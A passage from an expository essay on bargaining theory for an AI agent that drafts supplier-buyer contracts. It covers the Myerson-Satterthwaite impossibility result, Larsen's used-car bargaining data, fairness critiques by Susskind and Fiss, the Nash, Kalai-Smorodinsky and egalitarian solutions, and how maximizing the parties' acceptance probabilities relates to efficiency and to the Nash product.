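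Asking each party to distribute 100 points puts their preferences on a common scale, but it assumes that the dispute as a whole matters equally to both. Money is a better common unit for companies, though $10,000 may matter much more to a supplier close to insolvency than to a large buyer.

### Why private information prevents some good trades

So far the agent has known what each deal is worth to each side, or has had to trust what they told it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information places a limit on what any procedure can achieve. They considered a seller with one indivisible object and a single buyer, under these conditions:

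- Each party knows its own value for the object but not the other's. The two values are statistically independent, and both parties are neutral toward risk.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.
- Participation is voluntary, so each party, knowing its own value, must expect to do at least as well as it would without a trade.
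- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, if both parties act strategically, no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. This applies to haggling and sealed bids, and would apply equally to an AI mediator.

One scheme gets honest answers but needs a subsidy. The seller and the buyer each tell a mediator what the item is worth to them, and the mediator arranges a trade if the buyer's value is higher. The buyer pays the value the seller reported, and the seller receives the value the buyer reported. Neither can get a better price by lying, because the price depends only on the other's report. But if the seller reports 40 and the buyer 70, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and someone else has to supply the missing 30. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every efficient scheme needs a subsidy and calculate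 the smallest one. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the subsidy must average at least 16.7, which equals the average gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this case is for each side to name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade at the average of the two. Strategic sellers ask for more than the object is worth to them, and strategic buyers offer less. For example, a seller who values the object at 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20. The two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but because these are the least valuable ones, the parties lose only about 16% of the total gain.

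Whether efficient trade is possible depends on the conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. Similarly, if everyone knows that neither the supplier nor the buyer could get more than 80 elsewhere, an agent that knows how to create the 160 can propose 80 each without asking about their outside options. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible if the parties are risk-averse enough.

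Deals over several things can be easier or harder than the sale of one object. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two parties and two different assets in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. If one party owns both assets, efficient trade is impossible when they are worth more together than separately, but can be possible when they are worth less together. If each party owns one asset, the results are reversed. For example, if two companies each own one of two patents that a product needs, each may be willing to pay more for the other's patent than the minimum the other would accept for it.

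A mediator who goes back and forth between the parties may do better than one who asks each for a number and then announces a deal. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets the parties privately, helps each gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes the terms. In the model, this procedure always allows an efficient settlement, while a one-step procedure does not always do so. Myerson and Satterthwaite, by contrast, assume that the parties know their own values from the start. An AI agent could easily hold many rounds of private talks, but the result applies only where people are still working out what they want.

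### The loss in used-car bargaining

In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2020), Larsen measured how much value real negotiators lose. He studied about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six US wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. If the highest bid was below the seller's secret minimum, the bidder could negotiate with the seller, usually by phone through the auction house.

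Nobody recorded what the cars were worth to each side, so Larsen had to estimate it. He inferred the buyers' values from the auction prices and the sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. A seller who accepts a price must value the car at no more than that price, and one who walks away must value it at no less. These responses gave him only upper and lower limits for the sellers' values, so his results are ranges.

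The parties lost 17% to 23% of the possible gains on cars that dealers sold, or $422 to $1,139 per negotiation. On cars that institutions sold, they lost 12% to 20%. About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in roughly half to two-thirds of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The parties negotiated only over price, so these figures leave out the kind of loss that the supplier and the buyer suffer when they sign the midway split.

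Very little of this loss came from the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. For cars that dealers sold, Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure would fall only $9 to $59 short of capturing every gain, while actual bargaining fell $377 to $1,123 short of that procedure. So there seems to be much room for improvement. The best procedure may be impractical, though, because it requires everyone to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed and to understand why honesty is in their interest. Larsen also points out that the other causes of failure might disappear if the parties had complete information.

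A more efficient procedure can still leave one side worse off. Larsen estimated that if the seller made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the total gains would come close to the best attainable, but the buyer's average gain would fall from about $830 to between $474 and $649.

Human intermediaries already recover some of the lost trades. Larsen, Lu and Zhang's *Intermediaries in Bargaining* analyzed tens of thousands of wholesale used-car negotiations that a company's employees mediated by phone. High-performing mediators were about 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. They did this by helping buyers and sellers agree faster, not by pushing parties who disagreed to keep talking.

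## The case for proposing a fair deal

An agent that proposes only efficient deals must still choose among them, and in the equal case that choice can shift 100 from one party to the other. If the agent has no standard for dividing the gains, the split will depend on something else, such as which side can hold out longer or which draft the program happens to find first. Those who favor fairness argue that whoever writes the terms shares responsibility for the division and should be able to justify it to both sides.

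### A mediator's responsibility for the terms

Stulberg was attacking a proposal in Susskind (1981), *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*. Susskind, who headed the urban planning department at MIT, wanted mediators of environmental disputes to take responsibility for protecting people who are affected but absent from the talks, making the agreement as fair and stable as possible, and ensuring that it sets a good precedent.

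Susskind doubted that a signature shows that a deal is fair. A powerful party may hold out until the others realize that they can take a small gain or get nothing. Everyone then signs, some less willingly than others. He thought mediators should avoid such agreements because the public learns from them that pressure works, and because weaker groups that can still block a project will be less willing to negotiate next time. He suggested that mediators should help weaker parties bargain, and should probably stay out of disputes where power is too unequal for an acceptable agreement.

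Susskind also worried about people who weren't part of the negotiations. In one of his cases, a mediator helped settle a dispute about converting the Brayton Point power station in Massachusetts from oil to coal. The public took no direct part in the talks, and Susskind warned that the agreement might worsen acid rain across the Northeast.

Susskind limited his claim to environmental disputes. In labor talks, he wrote, the parties that matter are presumed to be at the table and will usually face each other again within a few years. A supply contract resembles a labor agreement in both respects, so only part of his argument applies to it. The point about precedent applies best, because a human mediator's habits affect only the disputes that mediator handles, while a company could use one agent to draft thousands of contracts. If the agent tends to favor whichever side holds out, that tendency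 will affect all of them.

### How unequal resources shape a settlement

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, made a more general attack in *Against Settlement* (1984). US courts and law schools were then promoting negotiated settlements as a gentler and cheaper alternative to trials. Fiss compared settlement to plea bargaining, in which a defendant may consent more because of pressure than because of the merits of the case.

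Supporters of settlement, he argued, picture two neighbors of roughly equal means who each predict what a court would decide and agree on something close to it. But many lawsuits set an injured worker against a large corporation, or a member of a racial minority against a police department. The poorer side's lack of money can then lower the settlement in several ways:

- It may be unable to gather and analyze the information it needs to predict the result of a trial.
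- It may need the money immediately and therefore accept less than its claim is worth.
- It may be unable to pay for a trial, and the richer side can subtract the cost of one from its offer.

Suppose an injured worker can expect a court to award 100 but would have to spend 30 on the case. A trial is then worth 70 to the worker, so an offer of 71 is worth accepting. The worker avoids the trial but still gives up 29, almost as much as the trial would have cost. Neither consent nor efficiency counts against this offer, because the worker has good reason to accept it and settling saves both sides the expense of a trial.

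Fiss conceded that money also influences trials, since richer parties can present their cases better. But a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to contribute. Fiss expected these measures to help only a little, but settlement lacks even these. He also saw a difference in principle, because inequalities of wealth are treated as a legitimate part of bargaining, while a court at least tries to resist them.

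Smith (1996), in *Danger-Inequality of Resources Present*, was less worried about unequal resources in environmental mediation. Smith found that most of the evidence for the danger was anecdotal or theoretical, and expected safeguards in the process to protect the weaker side. Smith also assumed that most parties would mediate only if they thought they had, or could get, the resources to do it well. That assumption is plausible for an environmental group that can go to court instead, but much less so for a worker who can't afford a trial.

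Fiss would probably not have been satisfied with a program that drafts fair settlements. He believed that courts have a public duty to interpret the law, which they can't perform when the parties settle, even on good terms. His argument still gives a proposer a reason to examine the terms of a deal that both sides understand and accept, because unequal resources can affect those terms.

### Three formulas for a fair division

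A program can't aim at fairness until someone defines it. Bargaining theory offers several definitions, all based on each side's gain over the disagreement point. The calculations below use the outside options as the disagreement point, although people can dispute that choice too.

Let s and b be the supplier's and the buyer's gains. Let S and B be the largest gains each could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point.

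| Solution | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Make s × b as large as possible | Shift value to one side as long as its gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Make s and b as large as possible while s/S = b/B | Give both sides the same percentage of their best possible gain |
| Egalitarian | Make s and b as large as possible while s = b | Give both sides the same gain |

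With side payments, the parties can divide the 160 however they like. If the supplier gets t, the buyer gets 160 − t. In the equal case, where both outside options are 30, the Nash solution maximizes (t − 30) × (130 − t). This product peaks halfway between 30 and 130, so each side gets 80. In the unequal case, where the supplier's outside option is 60 and the buyer's is 20, the product is (t − 60) × (140 − t). It peaks at t = 100, so the supplier gets 100 and the buyer gets 60.

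The egalitarian solution gives the same answers. Each side gains 50 in the equal case and 40 in the unequal case. The two rules agree because a side payment takes exactly as much from one party as it gives to the other, so every efficient deal has the same total gain, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution agrees as well. With side payments, either party's best possible gain is the whole surplus, so equal percentages are also equal amounts. All three rules therefore reduce to one formula:

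a party's payoff = its outside option + half of (joint value − the two outside options)

This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much it already has. If it isn't, the rules can lead to different deals.

The formula would help the injured worker, but only partly. Suppose a trial would cost the company 10 on top of the award of 100. At trial, the company would lose 110 and the worker would end up with 70 after legal costs of 30. Settling saves them 40 in total, and if they split that equally, the company pays the worker 90. That is much better for the worker than 71, but still 10 less than the expected award. If a trial would cost each side 30, the worker would get exactly 100. The worker's higher legal costs therefore still lower the settlement, because they leave the worker with less if there is no deal.

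### When the parties can't make side payments

Now suppose the supplier and the buyer can't pay each other, perhaps because company rules forbid it. They can still choose a delivery date between their preferred dates. In the unequal case, all three rules let the supplier decide the payment date, but the rules lead to different delivery dates.

| Solution | Move from the buyer's preferred delivery date toward the supplier's | Supplier | Buyer | Gains | Joint value |
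|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% | 80 | 80 | 20 and 60 | 160 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 19.5% | 83.9 | 64.4 | 23.9 and 44.4 | 148.3 |
| Egalitarian | 40% | 88 | 48 | 28 and 28 | 136 |

For every 1 that the supplier gains on delivery, the buyer loses 4. If the supplier starts with a gain of 20 and the buyer with 60, that change would raise the supplier's gain by 5% and reduce the buyer's by almost 7%, so the Nash solution leaves the delivery date where the buyer wants it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same share, about 68%, of the most it could gain, which is 35 for the supplier and 65 for the buyer. The egalitarian solution moves the date until the gains are equal, even though the supplier gains only 8 from the move while the buyer loses 32.

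All three deals are Pareto-efficient when side payments are impossible, but the deal with equal gains produces 24 less joint value than the best deal. With side payments, each party could gain 40 instead of 28. An agent that wants equal gains should therefore look for a permitted way to transfer money, such as changing the price of the goods, before it gives up terms that produce more joint value.

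### The axioms behind the formulas

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash introduced a way to choose between rules like these. He listed conditions, called axioms, that a reasonable rule should satisfy, and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) compares the axioms behind several such rules.

All three solutions satisfy *symmetry*, which means that parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also satisfy *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. The egalitarian solution guarantees only that no other deal is better for both sides, so it can miss a deal that would help one side and leave the other no worse off.

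A solution is *scale invariant* if the deal it selects doesn't depend on the units used for each party's preferences. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, but the egalitarian solution isn't. If the agent doubled all the buyer's numbers in the last example, the egalitarian solution would move the delivery date 56% of the way toward the supplier's preference instead of 40%. As with adding up values, the agent avoids this problem if it measures both sides' gains in money.

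The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions respond differently when the set of possible deals changes. The Nash solution satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that removing deals it didn't choose doesn't change its choice. Suppose a regulation prevents the delivery date from moving more than 30% toward the supplier's preference. The Nash solution stays at 80 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes from 83.9 and 64.4 to about 81.5 and 73.8, even though its earlier choice is still allowed, because the regulation has lowered the supplier's best possible result. The main dispute over the two rules is whether that should weaken the supplier's claim.

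The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies *individual monotonicity* instead. New options can't harm a party as long as they leave the other party's best possible gain unchanged. The Nash solution lacks this property. Suppose two parties can choose a deal that gives either one 100 and the other nothing, a deal that gives each of them 75, or any mix of these. The Nash solution gives each party 75. Then they discover a deal that gives the first party 100 and the second 70, which can also be mixed with the others. The Nash solution switches to the new deal, so the second party loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises each party's gain from 75 to about 77.

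The egalitarian solution has a stronger property, called *strong monotonicity*, which means that new options never make anyone worse off, even if they change what the parties could hope for. But to use this solution, the agent must be able to compare one party's gains with the other's.

With more than two parties, no rule satisfies all four axioms that characterize the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Han and colleagues use a version that raises the lowest percentage as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This version requires a weaker form of monotonicity.

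### An objection based on coin flips

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that the two best-known solutions are irrational. An arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people. If a coin flip is possible, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions require one, and neither allows the arbitrator simply to give the object to one of them. But under the standard theory of rational choice, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes:

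value of the coin flip = ½ × value of giving it to the first person + ½ × value of giving it to the second

An average can't be higher than both of the numbers in it, so an arbitrator who follows this theory can't strictly prefer the coin flip to both of its possible outcomes.

Peitler turns this into an axiom called *no benefit of randomization*. If a rule selects a deal when lotteries are impossible, that deal must still be among the rule's best when lotteries become possible. He proves that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both violate this axiom. He also describes a lottery that may destroy the object before anyone gets it. Both solutions would choose this lottery over giving the object to one person, even if the chance of destroying it were 99%.

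Some philosophers and economists answer that an equal chance is itself a form of fairness, so a fair arbitrator need not choose as a single rational person would. Peitler thinks the coin flip appeals to people largely for other reasons. They may enjoy being treated equally in public, the flip can break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a favorite. Without these reasons, he sees no benefit in flipping the coin, since only one person can end up with the object.

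The objection has little force for the supplier and the buyer. Peitler's axiom makes no difference when the parties can reach every compromise that a lottery could produce on average, as they can with side payments or an adjustable delivery date. It matters when they can't split what is at stake or compensate whoever loses out, such as when two firms want the same exclusive license.

Peitler's alternative is also a poor guide to dividing money. The *relative utilitarian* solution scores each party's gain from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best possible gain, and selects the deals with the highest total score. In the unequal case with side payments, the best possible gain is 80 for each party, so the scores of every efficient deal add up to 1. A deal that gives the supplier 140 and the buyer 20 therefore ties with one that gives them 100 and 60. Peitler accepts this result for dividing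 a dollar and allows a secondary principle to break ties. But an agent that needs to divide the gain would then have to rely on the tie-breaker.

Under some bargaining solutions, a tiny advantage can give one player almost everything. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) considers two players who can divide one unit in any way, then adds a deal that gives the first player the whole unit and the second a very small amount. The relative utilitarian solution is that deal, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions stay close to half each.

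### Whether fairness has a single meaning

A skeptic could say these differences make fairness useless as a target. If three respectable formulas give the buyer 80, 64.4 or 48, a company could choose whichever favors its customer and call the result fair.

The three formulas differ less than they seem to. When the parties can make side payments and value each dollar equally, all three choose the same deal once the disagreement point is fixed. Many commercial contracts include a price, so this is common. Steinerberger measured how far apart the solutions can be without side payments, when each player's best possible gain is 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are at most about 0.37 apart, which he considers close. In that worst case, the Nash solution gives the players 0.5 and 1, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 0.67. The difference for the second player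 is a third of its best possible gain, so the choice of formula can still matter a great deal.

Some rules that sound fair are still bad choices for an agent whose proposals need both sides' consent, because they can leave one side worse off than no deal. Han and colleagues treat groups of people as bargainers who have to share one prediction model. In one test, the model used age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Age was roughly ten times more useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes. One rule minimized the largest shortfall from any group's best possible result. It achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but made predictions for white workers worse than guessing the average. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution achieved 57% of the possible improvement for each group.

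To choose among the remaining rules, Han and colleagues recommend deciding which axioms matter in the situation, then using the solution that follows from them. If the agent has only satisfaction scores that it can't compare between parties, scale invariance is essential and the egalitarian solution is unsuitable. If the parties count their gains in money and want a guarantee that new options will never hurt either of them, the egalitarian solution is the natural choice. The company running the agent should decide before it knows which party will benefit, and tell both parties its decision. In the example without side payments, the buyer would prefer the Nash solution and the supplier the egalitarian one, so choosing afterwards would look like taking sides.

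### Whether people accept computed divisions

People may also refuse a division because a formula produced it, or because their own idea of fairness is different. In the Colored Trails experiment, people accepted most of the few offers that a program computed with the Nash bargaining solution. But they didn't know whether an offer came from a person or a program, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when they do know.

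Steinerberger cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as some evidence that people prefer divisions closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than to the Nash solution. If that preference holds for contracts without side payments, an agent could use it to choose between the two solutions, though it wouldn't show that the more popular one is fairer.

Some people will still object to an equal division of the gains. A buyer who compares totals, as some of the Colored Trails responders seemed to do, may resent getting 60 when the supplier gets 100. The agent can explain that the supplier had a better alternative, but the buyer may reasonably reply that this advantage shouldn't count.

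How the agent reaches its proposal may matter too. Peitler notes that a person might rather lose a public coin flip than learn that the other side gets the object, because the coin treats both of them alike. Similarly, a supplier and a buyer might accept a division more readily if they agreed on the formula before seeing the result and could correct the values the agent had recorded for them. For example, the buyer could point out that its preferred delivery date is worth 100 to it, not 80.

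## When the most acceptable deal is also efficient or fair

An agent that aims only at acceptance may still propose an efficient or fair deal, because people tend to accept what is good for them. Whether it does depends on how each party's chance of accepting changes with the terms.

Suppose the agent sends one draft to the supplier and the buyer, who answer separately. Call the draft x, the probability that the supplier accepts it p1(x), and the probability that the buyer accepts it p2(x). If the answers are independent, so that knowing one would tell the agent nothing about the other, then

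probability that both accept = p1(x) × p2(x)

An agent that maximizes acceptance picks the draft with the highest product of the parties' acceptance probabilities. Suppose two parties each have a 75% chance of accepting one draft, and have 90% and 60% chances of accepting another. The agent picks the first, because its product is 56% and the second's is 54%.

Four conditions determine how closely this choice matches the other two targets:

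- Each party becomes more likely to accept whenever a deal becomes more valuable to it.
- Nothing except the deal's true value to a party affects its chance of accepting.
- The agent compares all feasible deals.
- The two answers are independent.

### Why the winning draft can be efficient

If all four conditions hold, the winning draft is Pareto-efficient. The proof takes two lines:

1. If the winner x were not Pareto-efficient, some feasible deal y would be better for one party and no worse for the other.
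2. One party would then be more likely to accept y than x, and the other at least as likely, so y would have the higher product and x would not have won.

The proof also assumes that there is at least one deal both parties might accept, since otherwise every product is zero. The acceptance model has to rank the deals in the same order as each party does, but the agent doesn't need to know how much better one deal is than another.

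With side payments, the winner must therefore have the full joint value of 160. But the proof requires all of the first three conditions.

An agent that looks only at acceptance has no reason to prefer the better of two deals that are both certain to be accepted. For example, if the agent is sure that both reservation values lie between 20 and 45, it can be sure that both parties would accept either the midway split, which gives each of them 50, or the deal worth 80 to each. The agent could break such ties by choosing the deal with the highest joint value, which wouldn't lower the chance of acceptance.

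Almost the same problem arises when the parties are nearly certain to accept either deal. Suppose each party's chance of accepting is about 99.995% for the midway split and even closer to 100% for the better deal. In theory the agent would choose the better deal, but choosing the midway split would cause only about one extra failure in 11,000 proposals. A model trained on a few thousand answers can't detect a difference that small, so its errors would determine which deal the agent proposes.

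The agent can also miss the efficient deal by never considering it. Suppose it examines only compromises that move the payment date and the delivery date by the same share toward the supplier's preference. All of these have a joint value of 100. The proof still holds within that list, since no deal on it is better for both sides than the one the agent picks, but the deal worth 160 isn't on the list. A language model that writes five drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted acceptance may have the same problem.

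Finally, a party may judge a deal by something other than its value. For example, a buyer with fixed-pie bias may distrust any terms the supplier likes, and so accept the midway split 90% of the time but the deal worth 80 only 60% of the time. If the supplier is equally likely to accept either, an agent that aims only for acceptance should propose the midway split. The way a draft presents its terms can have a similar effect.

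### When the winner is the Nash solution

The proof does not determine how the parties divide the 160. The split depends on the shape of their acceptance curves, which show how likely each party is to accept a deal of a given value.

Suppose the agent knows only that a party's reservation value lies somewhere between a lowest figure L and a highest figure H, and treats every value in between as equally likely. The party accepts a deal worth v if v is at least its reservation value. For values of v between L and H,

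probability of a yes = (v − L) / (H − L)

Using 1 for the supplier and 2 for the buyer, the product is

p1 × p2 = (v1 − L1)(v2 − L2) / ((H1 − L1)(H2 − L2))

The denominator is the same for every deal, so the agent maximizes (v1 − L1)(v2 − L2). This is the Nash product, with the lowest plausible reservation values as the disagreement point.

In the unequal case, suppose the supplier's reservation value lies between 60 and 120 and the buyer's between 20 and 120. If the supplier gets 100 and the buyer 60, the supplier accepts with probability 40/60 and the buyer with probability 40/100, so both accept with probability 0.27. If each gets 80, the probabilities are 20/60 and 60/100, and both accept with probability 0.20. The most acceptable deal is therefore 100 and 60, the same as the Nash solution based on the outside options. Even this deal fails almost three times out of four, because the agent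 knows so little about what the parties will accept.

The lower ends of the ranges matter most here, and they can differ from the outside options. If some suppliers underestimate their alternatives and would settle for 40, the supplier's range starts at 40 and the best draft becomes 90 for the supplier and 70 for the buyer. The supplier then loses 10 because of other suppliers' mistake.

The upper ends matter only if the agent can make one party certain to accept. If the supplier's range were 60 to 90, the agent would offer it exactly 90, because a higher offer would lower the buyer's chance of accepting without raising the supplier's, which is already 100% at 90.

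An agent working only for the supplier would send the same draft as the neutral agent in the original example. It maximizes the supplier's expected gain, which is the supplier's gain times the buyer's chance of accepting. At 100 for the supplier, this is 40 × 0.4, or 16, while at 90 or 110 it is 15. By the same reasoning, the buyer's agent would also choose 100 and 60. With evenly spread reservation values, each side's gain is proportional to its chance of accepting, so all three agents maximize the same product. With other acceptance curves, their choices can differ.

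### An explanation of the Nash product

A mediator who chooses a deal by multiplying two negotiators' satisfaction scores will find it hard to explain to them why she multiplies. *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2018) offers an explanation. In its model, the mediator proposes one deal, which each side privately accepts or refuses. She multiplies the two sides' probabilities of acceptance, so she can defend her proposal as the deal most likely to be accepted by both.

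To estimate the probability that a party will accept a deal, the mediator compares the deal with a lottery. With probability p, the lottery offers the party the best deal it could hope for; otherwise, it offers a deal no better than walking away. Bastianello and LiCalzi assume that the party would certainly accept the best deal and certainly refuse the other, so it would accept the lottery's offer with probability p. If the mediator thinks the party is equally likely to accept the deal she is assessing, she assigns that deal the probability p.

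The buyer's range of 20 to 120 breaks one of these assumptions. The supplier can get 60 elsewhere, so a well-informed buyer knows it can get at most 100 and should always accept 100. A range that extends to 120 allows for buyers who expect too much. If the range ends at 100, the most acceptable deal still gives the buyer 100 and the supplier 60.

The match with the Nash solution is exact if the mediator's probability that a party will accept a deal equals the party's utility from it, rescaled to run from 0 for no deal to 1 for the best deal. Bastianello and LiCalzi show that this holds if the parties rank lotteries by expected utility and the mediator believes that they are more likely to accept any deal or lottery they rank higher. But a model trained on real answers may not meet this requirement, because a party that gains twice as much from a deal isn't necessarily twice as likely to accept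 it.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a different way to score deals, without using money or lotteries. A deal's score for a party is the share of all possible deals that the party likes no better. This would be the party's chance of accepting the deal if it set its minimum by picking a possible deal at random. Without side payments, the deal where each side wins the issue it values more scores 87.5% for both the supplier and the buyer, if all combinations of dates count equally. The midway split scores 50%. Echenique and Núñez choose the deal whose lower score is as high as possible, which here is also the efficient deal worth 80 to each side. The scores depend on which deals count as possible and how much weight each gets, so whoever sets these can influence the result.

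### S-shaped acceptance curves

The program that Gal and colleagues trained on Colored Trails used an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, instead of a straight line. A simple version depends only on how far a deal exceeds the party's reservation value:

probability of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × gain))

Here the gain is the deal's value minus the party's reservation value, and k is the steepness of the curve. The party is now equally likely to accept or refuse a deal worth exactly its reservation value. When k is high, the party's answers are easy to predict, because it accepts almost every deal worth more than that and refuses almost every deal worth less.

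Suppose both reservation values are 30, so the parties have 100 to divide. The supplier has a steepness of 0.2 and the buyer 0.05. With a gain of 20, the supplier accepts 98% of the time and the buyer only 73%. The product is highest when moving a little more money to either side would no longer help, which happens when

0.2 × (1 − p1) = 0.05 × (1 − p2)

The solution gives the supplier a gain of about 26 and the buyer a gain of about 74, for total payoffs of 56 and 104. The agent gives the supplier about 24 less than an equal split would, which raises the probability that both sides accept from 92% to 97%.

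The agent gives the buyer the larger share because a modest gain makes the supplier almost certain to accept, while the buyer needs a much larger gain to be as likely to accept. The split reverses when there is little to divide. If the total gain were only 10, the supplier would get about 9.8 of it, because a small gain makes the supplier much more likely to accept but has almost no effect on the buyer.

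Neither result has much to do with fairness. The buyer's curve may be flat because the buyer is erratic, or because the agent has few of the buyer's past answers to go on. In the example with 100 to divide, a new customer could get better terms than a loyal one just because the agent has less data on the new customer. Customers who understood this would also have a reason to answer unpredictably.

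John Nash used the same type of curve in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*. A separate number for each player controlled how sharply the player's probability of accepting changed. Nash reported that he had to make the two numbers equal to get "desirable results", and suggested that this could be justified as impartial. A company could similarly require its agent to use the same steepness for both parties. This would remove the advantage of being unpredictable, but the model would predict the parties' answers less accurately.

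A party can also gain by being harder to please. Bastianello and LiCalzi give an example where each party's chance of accepting is its share of the gain raised to a power. Suppose the power is 2 for the supplier and 1 for the buyer. At an equal split, the supplier accepts 25% of the time and the buyer 50%. The most acceptable deal then gives the supplier two-thirds of the gain. In general, each party's share equals its own power divided by the sum of the two powers, and the deal is still efficient.

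### When the parties' answers are related

So far, the agent could learn nothing about one party's answer from the other's. In a real negotiation, both may be eager to sign before the end of the financial year, which makes them more likely to say yes together. A rise in market prices could have the opposite effect, making the supplier harder to please because it could sell for more elsewhere, and the buyer easier to please because it would have to pay more elsewhere.

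Bastianello and LiCalzi use a copula, a function that combines two separate probabilities into a joint one. If the answers are as positively related as possible, the joint probability equals the lower of p1 and p2. If they are as negatively related as possible, it equals p1 + p2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. In the unequal case, with the ranges of 60 to 120 and 20 to 120, this changes which draft wins:

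| Supplier and buyer get | Separate chances | Independent | Positively related | Negatively related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 0.33 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90 and 70 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 and 60 | 0.67 and 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 120 and 40 | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Bastianello and LiCalzi link the positive extreme to the egalitarian solution and the negative extreme to the relative utilitarian solution. But they measure equality in chances of acceptance, not in money. When the parties' answers are positively related, each has a 50% chance of accepting the winning deal, but one gains 30 over its outside option and the other gains 50.

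An agent can rule out some drafts even if it doesn't know how the two sides' answers are related. The deal worth 120 to the supplier and 40 to the other side always has a 20% chance of success, because the supplier is certain to accept it. A deal can't succeed more often than its less willing party accepts it, so any draft that either side would accept less than 20% of the time is less likely to succeed than this one. This leaves deals that give the supplier between 72 and 120.

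Even when the two sides' answers are related, a deal that is better for both never has a lower chance of joint acceptance, though it can tie with a worse one. Bastianello and LiCalzi show that, except in special cases, no copula produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because choosing the deal with the highest chance of joint acceptance satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't.

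### Nash's demand game

Nash had already connected his solution with uncertainty in a different way. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) studied what is now called the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a payoff without knowing the other's demand. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, there is no deal.

In the equal case, the supplier and the buyer have 160 to divide and can each get 30 elsewhere. If both demand 80, neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because asking for more would end the deal and asking for less would leave money unclaimed. The same is true if the supplier demands 125 and the buyer 35. The game has infinitely many such equilibria, so it can't be used to predict how the parties will divide the money.

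Nash's remedy was to make the limit slightly uncertain. Van Essen (2014) explains in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors* that compatible demands still succeed for certain in this smoothed game. Demands slightly over the limit also have some chance of success, but that chance falls quickly toward zero as they exceed it by more. A player who asks for more now gains a little if the deal succeeds but makes success a little less likely.

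Suppose the supplier demands 125 and the buyer 35, so their gains are 95 and 5. Asking for 1 more puts the deal at the same risk whichever side does it, but it would raise the supplier's gain by about 1% and the buyer's by 20%. The buyer therefore has a much stronger reason to ask for more. The two sides have equally strong reasons only when their gains are equal.

The algebra is similar to that of the acceptance-maximizing agent. Let s and b be the gains that the supplier and the buyer demand, and let h be the probability that their demands are compatible. The supplier chooses s to maximize s × h. Since it can't change b, this is the same as maximizing s × b × h. By the same reasoning, the buyer's choice of b also maximizes s × b × h. The pair of demands with the highest value of this product is therefore an equilibrium. As the uncertainty shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the compatible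 pair with the highest s × b, which is the Nash solution.

In Nash's game, however, the parties know each other's preferences and are unsure only whether their demands are jointly feasible, while an acceptance-maximizing agent knows which deals are feasible but not which ones the parties will accept. Nash also let the uncertainty shrink to zero, which removes most of the effect its exact form has on the result. The agent's uncertainty remains, so the shape of the acceptance curves can move the result from an equal split to 26 and 74.

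Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa were early critics of Nash's smoothing argument. They called it ingenious and mathematically sound, but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, 2020).

Duman and Trockel show that Nash gets an equal split because his smoothing treats the two players symmetrically. If the same demands can carry different risks for each player, the method can select any efficient division that leaves both sides with some gain. In one version, when one player has an 81% chance of success, the other has a 93% chance. As the uncertainty shrinks, the player facing the greater risk ends up with 25 of the 100 and the other with 75. Duman and Trockel conclude that the equal division is no more stable than the others, and that anyone who wants symmetry has to justify it on other grounds, such as justice.

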